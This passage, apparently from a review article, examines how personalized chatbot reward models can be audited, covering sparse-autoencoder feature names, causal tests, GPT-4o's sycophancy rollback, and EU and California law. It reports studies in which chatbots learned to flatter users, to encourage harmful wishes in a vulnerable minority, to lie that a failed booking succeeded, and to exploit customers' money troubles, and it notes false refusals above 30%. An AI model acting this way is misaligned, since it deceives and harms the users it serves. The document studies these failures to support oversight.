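The autoencoder clearly helps, but a correlation of 0.33 means that the phrase accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the feature's values. Some of the remaining variation comes from the judge's mistakes and the coarseness of the marks. The features that the researchers keep have higher correlations than the average. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features at once, a feature needs a correlation of about 0.18 to count as reliably described. If the mean of 0.33 covers all 32 features, those above the cutoff must average at least 0.42. A feature that barely passes is still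 a poor basis for an audit, since its phrase accounts for about 3% of the variation.

The test also can't detect when the phrase fits many other pairs on which the feature is zero, because the feature is active on all 300 pairs tested. For example, a feature called "invokes religious faith" might be active on mentions of prayer but not on mentions of church. It would pass the test, and a developer who held its weight fixed would wrongly assume that doing so covered religion in general.

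Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature of this kind in a language model. It identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", was correct but too broad. Another feature identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.99, but its description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was wrong.

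Language may matter for preference models too. Movva and colleagues removed all non-English text before training, although two thirds of Community Alignment is in other languages. They expect the method to work wherever the embedding model and the naming model handle the language well, but they haven't tested this.

They did test whether a rerun produces the same features. On the HH dataset, they repeated the procedure with a different embedding model, and separately with a different random starting point, then matched each original feature to the rerun feature with the most similar description. Most of the published matches are near-paraphrases, but one feature about withholding instructions for a harmful or rude act was matched with one about brief answers that lack detail. An auditor would read a weight on the first as a preference about safety and a weight on the second as a preference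 about length.

### Annotators' explanations and an expert check

Some Community Alignment annotators wrote why they preferred a response. The autoencoder did not use these explanations, so Movva and colleagues could use them as a check. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the four features active on that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when the researchers substituted four random inactive features.

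That second figure is high, given that the two responses supposedly did not differ on those features. Many explanations are vague enough to fit several features, and the researchers told the judge to ignore direction, so an annotator who enjoyed a discussion of AI would count as a match for "does not discuss AI". If the four features are equally likely to match and independent of each other, an active feature matches about 21% of explanations and an inactive one about 10%. By this estimate, annotators are about twice as likely to mention a feature when it is active, which is evidence that the names are meaningful, but they don't mention most active features.

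A feature's description can also fit the text without capturing why an annotator preferred it. One annotator preferred a plot outline because it was the most structured. The outline gave a number of minutes for each part of the story, and the outline's most active feature was about time management. But people struggle to explain their own choices, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the feature is wrong.

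Movva and colleagues also asked three machine learning researchers from outside the team to rate 47 features that predict choices on five datasets. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. But "interpretable" meant only that the phrase was clear and that a rater could easily decide whether a response fitted it. "Names of researchers and scientific authors" would also pass that test. Movva and colleagues call the exercise a basic "sniff test", which seems a fair description.

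### The sustainability example

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct description. Stressing environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues think annotators were objecting to an irrelevant topic, as in the example of the elegant outfit, but a reader could take the number as a sign of hostility to the environment.

In another pair, a user asked how a beginner could build a website. The rejected response opened with the environmental impact of having a website and recommended a web host that runs on renewable energy. Another user asked what was driving the growth of remote work, and the rejected response answered with environmental concerns.

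Irrelevance is a weaker explanation for remote work, since less commuting is a plausible reason to work from home. Attitudes probably also play some part, because the weight on sustainability differs with annotators' politics. Irrelevance may explain most of the average effect, while politics may explain some of the variation around it.

The weight can do harm even though the feature's name is right, because a model with one weight per feature applies it to every prompt. If someone asks how to cut their household's emissions and gets two answers that differ only in how much they stress sustainability, the model would give the one that stresses it more about a 33% chance of being chosen. A researcher could find out what annotators object to by showing them such pairs, both on prompts where sustainability matters and on prompts where it doesn't.

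### Correlation and cause

As Movva and colleagues note, a model can learn a feature whether or not that feature causes people's choices. Correlations may therefore be enough to predict what a chatbot will learn from a dataset, but they are not enough to conclude what a user values.

*RATE* (2024) tests whether an attribute of a response causes a reward model to score it differently. It has a language model rewrite the response to change only that attribute, but rewriting changes other things too. In one example, a response that began with a vowel and contained typos scored −7.6. The rewrite began with a consonant and scored −5.6, but it also fixed the typos, so the two-point difference could not be attributed to the vowel. *RATE* therefore rewrites the rewrite to restore the vowel, and compares the two rewritten versions. Both scored −5.6, so the vowel made no difference.

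Estimates from double rewriting differed substantially from simple correlations across several reward models and attributes. The method costs only about $60 for 25,000 film reviews. It is approximate, because no one can guarantee that a language model changes only one attribute when it rewrites a text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses similar rewrites as training data, treats a perfect rewrite as unattainable.

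An intervention by Movva and colleagues gives some evidence that a feature's description can match its effect on a model. On LMArena, the feature "refuses user's request" lowers a response's win rate by 31 points, and the pairs on which it is strongest mostly contain a proper refusal and an unsafe response. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs with the highest values and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would get 25%, and other scores barely changed. Random errors in the labels could have raised accuracy towards 25%, but not far beyond it. The original pairs must therefore teach a model to prefer unsafe answers, as the feature's name implies.

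In a conventional reward model, even a component's effect on the score is uncertain. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two ways of ranking a reward model's components by importance. Linear attribution credits each component with what it adds directly to the score, while the other method intervenes on the components and measures the effect. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.26 in the reward model that supplied Eldagla and colleagues' embeddings, and −0.03 in another widely used model. An auditor who relied on attribution would have been looking at the wrong components. Named features avoid this problem when the score is just their sum.

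### Starting from a name

Movva and colleagues find features first and then name them. Eldagla and colleagues started with named qualities, such as confidence, to interpret the population part of their model. For each quality, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differ only in that quality, and took the average difference between the embeddings as its direction. They then compared this direction with that of the population part using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

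The result depended on which model wrote the examples. For six concepts, the researchers gave the same instructions to a second language model and compared the two directions:

| Concept | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Mean | 0.67 |

Too few examples can't be the explanation, because directions from two halves of the same model's texts had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.99. For repetition, the directions from the two sets of texts partly oppose each other, even though both sets looked correct to the researchers. Excluding repetition would raise the mean cosine similarity between the two sets' directions to 0.85.

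Such differences matter because the alignments are small. The population part had cosines of 0.03 to 0.08 with the concepts. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions rarely exceeds 0.03, so a value of 0.08 is unlikely to be chance, but the concept still accounts for less than 1% of the direction. With alignments this weak, a second version of a concept may give the opposite sign. When Eldagla and colleagues repeated the measurement with the second model's texts, the order of the concepts stayed the same, but the alignment with diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. They recommend that researchers always report which model wrote the texts, or average the directions from several models.

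### Whether interpretable features are more useful

Most research on sparse autoencoders applies them to the internal states of language models, where they typically have tens of thousands of features. The results may not carry over to a list of 32 features, but they give reason not to treat readability as proof of quality.

Kantamneni and colleagues used a language model's internal states to predict 113 yes-or-no properties of texts, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary methods, then added a method based on autoencoder features to the options. The new method scored best in validation on 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance. The features also brought no overall gain when training examples were few or unbalanced, or when some labels were wrong.

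Reading the features was more useful, because it pointed to problems in two datasets. In a dataset for testing whether classifiers can tell human writing from a chatbot's, one of the most predictive features responded mainly to punctuation. The chatbot's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, a giveaway much like the brackets in LoRe's data. A feature for ungrammatical text led the researchers to suspect errors in a standard grammar dataset, and a panel of three language models disagreed with a quarter of its labels. The researchers later found that an ordinary classifier could have revealed both problems.

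In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable features are better for control. This is a different team from the one that trained the readable experts. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They used one score for how well descriptions predicted when features were active, and another for how well amplifying a feature steered the model's text towards the described concept while keeping it fluent and relevant.

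The rank correlation between the autoencoders' readability and steering scores was 0.30, which means the more readable of two randomly chosen autoencoders is also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, among autoencoders with about 50 active features, and it disappeared among those with 500 or more. This is mildly encouraging for preference models with only four active features.

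The team then selected the features that most changed the model's next word, which roughly doubled the steering scores. More readable autoencoders did not gain more from this selection (the correlation was −0.07), and the paper concludes that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the most effective features. But the gain is a percentage of each autoencoder's starting score, so autoencoders with low starting scores could improve the most. The correlation doesn't show how readability relates to steering after the selection.

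A more basic doubt is whether high scores for descriptions show that an autoencoder has learned anything meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some autoencoders normally and others with parts held at or near random values. The restricted ones did almost as well on standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
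| Reconstructing the internal state | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This result is less damning than it looks, because the most successful restricted version was not very random. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

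They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while explaining 71% of the variation. Movva and colleagues' autoencoder combines two of those three designs. Its task is far easier because it has to find only 32 broad contrasts, but the results on artificial data suggest it may miss rare ones. It outperforms principal components, which is some evidence that training matters. Comparing it with near-random directions on the same preference data would be a harder test and would need few resources.

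### Tests that would justify relying on a name

Defenders of named features can accept most of this. People can still check and correct an imperfect description, whereas a user embedding comes with no description to check. Movva and colleagues call their own descriptions "only a starting point" and advise people to read pairs with a range of feature values. Written profiles also need testing, because a judge may ignore them.

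*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and grades the evidence for a feature's description. Support is weak if the description rests only on selected examples, and moderate if it also predicts the feature's activity on unseen positive and negative examples. Strong support requires tests on hard cases, such as near misses and counterexamples, and evidence that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones. By this standard, the fidelity scores are roughly moderate evidence, though they include no pairs on which the feature is inactive.

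Stronger tests are easy to design for the feature about paragraphs. The main worry is that it also tracks spiritual content, which may usually come in paragraphs. People could label a few hundred pairs that separate the two, including religious answers written as lists and practical answers written as prose, along with pairs on which the feature is zero. They should label the format, not the content. A reviewer should also read pairs with middling feature values, since the strongest examples are the most likely to fit the description.

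An intervention would test this more directly. A language model could turn a list into paragraphs and back, and the feature's value should rise and then return to its original level. Rewriting a religious answer as a secular one in the same format should not change the value. If it does, the developer can correct the feature's name or stop letting the feature vary between users.

With selective personalization, a developer needs this level of evidence only for the features that may vary between users. A wrong name on a fixed feature can mislead someone who audits the population model, but the system can't use that feature to adapt to an individual. Testing one or two features thoroughly is much less work than testing all 32.

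Developers can sometimes avoid relying on a feature's description by measuring the preference directly. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and advise starting with simpler methods when the target is already known. Once an autoencoder has revealed that people disagree about lists, a developer could measure that preference by counting bullet points. The count might predict slightly less well than the learned feature, but its meaning would be clear.

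## What oversight loses when personalization is opaque, and how developers decide

A reviewer who can't read a user embedding or an adapter has to work from the chatbot's behaviour, which answers part of each of the four audit questions:

| Audit question | What behaviour can show | What needs a readable part |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model learn about this user? | How responses change on the prompts the reviewer tries | Traits that nobody thought to test for |
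| Do the rules permit it? | Violations in the tested responses | Evidence that a forbidden trait has no effect on any prompt |
| Can someone correct or remove it? | Whether deleting the whole term changes the responses | Removing one inference and keeping the rest |
| Can someone check it for all users before release? | How the system treats a sample of users | A limit that also covers users who haven't joined yet |

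The last column holds only if the descriptions are accurate and nothing else in the system adapts to the user.

### What an outsider can tell from conversations

A regulator or a consumer group may have only transcripts. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much such an auditor can detect when a company's chatbot has a hidden sales goal. That isn't personalization from past choices, but the auditor has a similar problem, which is to determine whether the chatbot uses something about a person against them.

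In one example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

To measure this, the researchers wrote customer messages in pairs that differ by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They then calculated how much more the sales goal increased exploitation for the vulnerable customer than for the other one:

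targeting = (vulnerable, goal − vulnerable, no goal) − (control, goal − control, no goal)

Across nine open models, the result was 10.4 percentage points for financial strain, 6.7 for distress, and −3.4 for customers who said they didn't understand the subject.

The researchers also trained detectors on labeled replies. These recognized exploitative sales pushes with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, while general language models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

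The detector's test sets contained equal numbers of exploitative and other replies, so its 79% accuracy sounds more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is exploitative and the detector is right 79% of the time on both kinds. In a million conversations, it would flag 790 exploitative ones and about 210,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 270 would be correct. An auditor could use the detector to choose which transcripts to read, but not as grounds for accusing anyone.

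### A good average and a few harmed users

Developers can see more than transcripts, but they usually judge a new model by averages. Suppose personalization raises satisfaction by two points for 98% of users and lowers it by 30 points for the other 2%. The average still rises by 1.36 points. Looking at individual scores would reveal the 2%, unless those users give high ratings to the responses that harm them.

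In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, where the chatbot played a therapist, most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% gave a thumbs-up when it supported a harmful wish, such as using drugs. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from details about their character. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else sound advice.

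The change did not show up on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the trained chatbot scored about the same as before training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores.

This is early evidence from a small model, although the main effect also appeared in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The ratings came from language models, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real people rate chatbots this way.

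The chatbot in this experiment used the same weights for everyone and targeted people based on what it read about them. It had no per-user term, so a reviewer who inspected only such terms would have found nothing. Williams and colleagues expected adapters for individual users to make the problem worse, but did not test this. They also compare bad personalization to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present. Here the cue is the user's profile, so tests without that profile will not trigger the behaviour.

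### What happened with real feedback

Five months after that paper appeared, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that led it to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

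OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the positive results and finished the rollout on April 25, 2025. It changed the system prompt two days later and began a full rollback the day after that.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliable behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on checks, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

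The update went to all users and did not fit parameters to individuals, so it was not black-box personalization, but a per-user term would learn from the same kind of ratings. If approval pooled from many users misled OpenAI, one person's approval is unlikely to be a safer guide. OpenAI did see cases in which memory of a user made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

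Meta had similar trouble with heart reactions, which users give to about one message in 1,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which responses would get one. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the real change in reactions. Training a chatbot on it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, raised heart reactions by 28% in a live test. When the researchers pushed this training too far, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send hearts when a chatbot refuses a request.

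A reward model that predicts only one user reaction shows little about why a response scores well. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several interpretable user behaviours. Developers can then see which behaviour a chatbot has learned to exploit and reverse the sign of that part of the reward.

Meta also reported on the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The twelfth version had a win rate of 70.7% according to the reward model, but real users' engagement fell. The team now tries to keep that win rate below 65%. It also no longer considers models of users' reactions suitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, though it still uses them to help select training examples. For example, people often give a thumbs-up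 at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so a model trained on those ratings learns to reward flattery.

Later evidence from Anthropic suggests that real users do reward some responses that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, for cases that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

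Ratings were lower than average when users showed signs of having acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often with regret. Ratings stayed high when users had apparently adopted false beliefs. People who don't know a belief is false have no reason to complain, so relying on complaints would miss these cases. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes preferred the riskier response and did not reliably discourage such behaviour.

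### What a readable audit can catch

Researchers had already found that training on LMArena's choices made models less safe, and the readable audit by Movva and colleagues helped explain why. The strongest preference in the data was against refusals, which lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. Reversing 1,000 of the choices that reflected this preference raised a reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss elsewhere.

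A behavioural test would have caught part of this, since the original model did worse than guessing on safety questions, but it would not have shown which of the many thousands of choices were responsible. Readable features made the repair possible because they identified particular pairs that a person could read.

Two more of the five strongest features on LMArena were potentially unsafe. One was a dislike of responses that avoid sexual roleplay or descriptions. This effect remained after the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal in either response, so the dislike of refusals does not fully explain it.

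The same choices affect LMArena's public rankings of chatbots. With the reversed labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on the site's Elo scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to turn an even match into a 66% chance of winning. Developers who use the rankings to choose a model would therefore unknowingly reward unsafe answers.

This finding also shows a weakness in selective personalization, because holding a feature at its population value gives no protection if that value is harmful. A developer using LMArena data would have to set the weight on refusals deliberately, or repair the data, before letting other features vary by user.

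Inspecting the preference model does not check the chatbot itself. In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, the reward model scored responses with all emojis removed, so it couldn't have rewarded them. The chatbot's average emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A reviewer who found that the reward model put no weight on emojis would have wrongly concluded that training could not increase them.

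### Substitutes for inspection

Developers who use opaque terms can try to make up for the missing description in four ways.

**Testing a sample of users.** The developer loads the terms of some real users, runs a set of prompts and checks the responses. If a share f of users has a problem, the number needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of them is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − f)

That assumes the prompts always expose the problem. The last column shows the results if they expose it for only one affected user in ten.

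| Share of users affected | Users to test | Users to test if prompts expose one case in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 30,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 300,000 |

In a product with ten million users, 0.01% is 1,000 people. Williams and colleagues found that language models could recognize the harmful behaviour when it was obvious, but the tests had to use prompts like those from training, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

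Sampling evenly across demographic groups helps only to a point. In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that people in the same group can disagree about whether a response is harmful, and that one person's view can change. Someone might enjoy recommendations for food from their culture and later find them stereotyped. Cha also criticizes audits that test a chatbot with no memory of the user, because they examine a system that nobody uses.

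To compare a personalized model with the population model, the developer runs the same prompts with and without the user's term. Jiang and colleagues' paired messages suit this test well if the user's term replaces the sales goal. Suppose the population model encourages a reckless purchase in 4% of responses to an anxious user and 3% of responses to a calm one, and adding one person's embedding raises these rates to 24% and 5%. The targeting effect is (24 − 4) − (5 − 3), or 18 points. With 100 responses in each of the four conditions, the 95% margin of error is about ±11 points, so the effect is probably real.

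The population model's responses can be reused in every comparison, but each user's model must still generate 200 new ones for each vulnerability. Testing four vulnerabilities for a million users would take 800 million responses. The comparison also misses any fault that the two models share. If the population model flatters everyone, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, the measured difference could be zero.

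Fixed safety limits, such as a shared filter or safety reward, apply to every user, including future ones, and take few resources per person. But they can make a chatbot too cautious. In two early versions of Meta's character chatbots, false refusals on internal traffic rose above 30%. Dong and colleagues' safety tests showed that fitting a model to a narrow set of choices can weaken its earlier safety training. Han and colleagues' chatbots scored somewhat lower on safety after training on heart reactions, even with a separate safety reward.

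Limits can also lead a chatbot to cause harm in ways a filter doesn't recognize. In another of Williams and colleagues' experiments, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter had trouble recognizing this as harmful.

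Deleting or resetting a user's data takes little effort and doesn't require understanding what the system learned, but it removes harmless preferences too. It also depends on someone noticing the problem first. A reset can make an investigation harder, because it destroys the term that caused the behaviour.

Together, these methods cover more than any one of them alone. A fixed limit can stop obvious violations for everyone, while paired tests check a sample for subtler targeting. All four could still miss a rare trait that breaks no rule and that nobody thinks to test for.

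### How products personalize in late 2026

ChatGPT is a useful example of current practice because most of the personalization OpenAI describes is visible to the user. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says users can adjust warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis without changing ChatGPT's capabilities. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates these settings to December 19, 2025, and reports that each can be set to more, less or default. The four settings allow 81 combinations, few enough for a reviewer to test them all.

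Besides these settings, users can choose an overall personality and write custom instructions, and ChatGPT can store memories about them. OpenAI warns that a saved memory may override the chosen personality, for example if it records that the user wants serious, professional answers. Testing the 81 combinations without memories would miss such conflicts.

ChatGPT's memory now depends less on what users explicitly ask it to save. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a process called "dreaming", which reviews past chats in the background and picks out information to remember. OpenAI says relevant details may be added to new conversations and can change over time. A user who checks the memory today may therefore find something different next month.

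Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to read and manage a summary of what it remembers. Thurrott quotes OpenAI's explanation that the older saved memories went stale and could contradict one another, as with "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". OpenAI also said the summary would give users more visibility and control.

One user disagreed in a post on OpenAI's forum, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, arguing that people who use memory to configure the chatbot need a change history and exact entries that the system can't rewrite or merge. A readable summary can still be a poor record of what the system changed and when.

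A readable memory also doesn't guarantee that the chatbot follows it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* cites OpenAI's own figures, in which ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. The chatbot's behaviour still differs from the text in many cases.

OpenAI tells users who want to delete information to remove the saved memory, the chat in which they first shared the information, and any copies in files or connected apps. Deleting only the chat may leave the memory in place. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

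OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that it offers such choices because one default can't suit 500 million weekly users in every culture. This argument supports personalization of some kind, but it doesn't favour readable text over fitted parameters. Kirk and colleagues note in *PRISM-X* that most deployed chatbots personalize in a similar way.

Some developers now also test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model. In experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, the researchers measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and decisions changed.

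Researchers recommend going further. Movva and colleagues want developers to decide which features may vary between users before personalizing a model for anyone. Williams and colleagues call for tests tailored to the conversations a model was trained on. Cha wants users to be able to report harm and challenge the system's assumptions during a conversation, but warns that this could burden members of minority groups, who might have to disclose more about themselves and correct the system more often.

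### What the law requires

No general European Union rule requires a developer to use named features, but several laws make opaque terms harder to defend. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, lets people obtain a copy of their personal data, correct it and, in many cases, have it erased. An embedding fitted to one identifiable person is probably personal data. A company could hand over the numbers, but the person could not tell whether they were accurate.

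When an automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, the GDPR requires the company to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that disclosing a complex formula alone does not meet this requirement. The requirement could apply to a personalized model that helped decide who gets a loan, but not to a chatbot's choice between lists and paragraphs.

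The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 17, 2024, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations in plain language. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. These duties clearly cover a personalized feed of posts, but they fit a chatbot's private answers less well, since the chatbot isn't ranking content that other people have published.

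The EU's AI Act addresses the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues simulated. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned AI systems that materially distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability or social or economic situation, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Developers can break this rule unintentionally, so they have a reason to check what their per-user terms have learned. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation, but only of decisions that seriously affect them and rely on systems it classes as high-risk.

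California's privacy law treats inferences about a consumer's preferences as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Residents can ask covered companies to disclose, delete and, since January 2023, correct such data. As in Europe, correcting an inference is easy when it is written as a sentence and much harder when it is spread across an embedding.

### A choice for one product

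Suppose a credit union offers a budgeting chatbot to 200,000 members, who each ask about ten questions a month. The median member has compared 12 pairs of answers. The developer can offer four style settings like ChatGPT's, or fit an embedding to each member's choices.

| | Four style settings | An embedding for each member |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 81 combinations × 500 prompts = 40,500 responses | 3,000 sampled members × 800 responses = 2.4 million |
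| Testing later | When the chatbot or the settings change | Also whenever the embeddings change |
| Reply to a member who asks what the system learned | The four settings | A list of numbers and some test results |
| Correcting one mistake | Change one setting | Delete the embedding and start again |
| What testing could miss | Faults on untested prompts | The same, plus faults that affect fewer than one member in 1,000 |

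The embedding would have to bring a large benefit to justify this extra work. Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that it would not improve accuracy with 12 pairs per member. *PRISM-X* is slightly more hopeful, with a figure implying that users would prefer the individually tuned chatbot to the pooled one in about 51% of comparisons. If that rate held for single answers, members would prefer the personalized version for 1.02 million of their two million monthly answers and the pooled version for 980,000, a net gain of 40,000.

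Suppose the embeddings also lead the chatbot to encourage reckless spending by one member in 1,000. That would harm 200 people, or one for every 200 additional answers that a member slightly prefers. The harm rate is invented, but the credit union would need to test thousands of members to rule it out. Many members are also likely to mention money trouble, the vulnerability that chatbots exploited most in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

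The style settings are the better choice here, but they do nothing for members who never open the menu. The developer could therefore add one learned weight for lists versus paragraphs, show it to the member and let them change it. The warmest setting needs extra testing, because the fine-tuned chatbots in *PRISM-X* became friendlier and more flattering.

A different product could justify the embeddings. If the same developer made an app that suggests names for fictional characters, a bad inference would do little harm, and regular users might make hundreds of choices. The developer could compare the embeddings with a pooled model in a blind trial and keep them if users clearly preferred the results.
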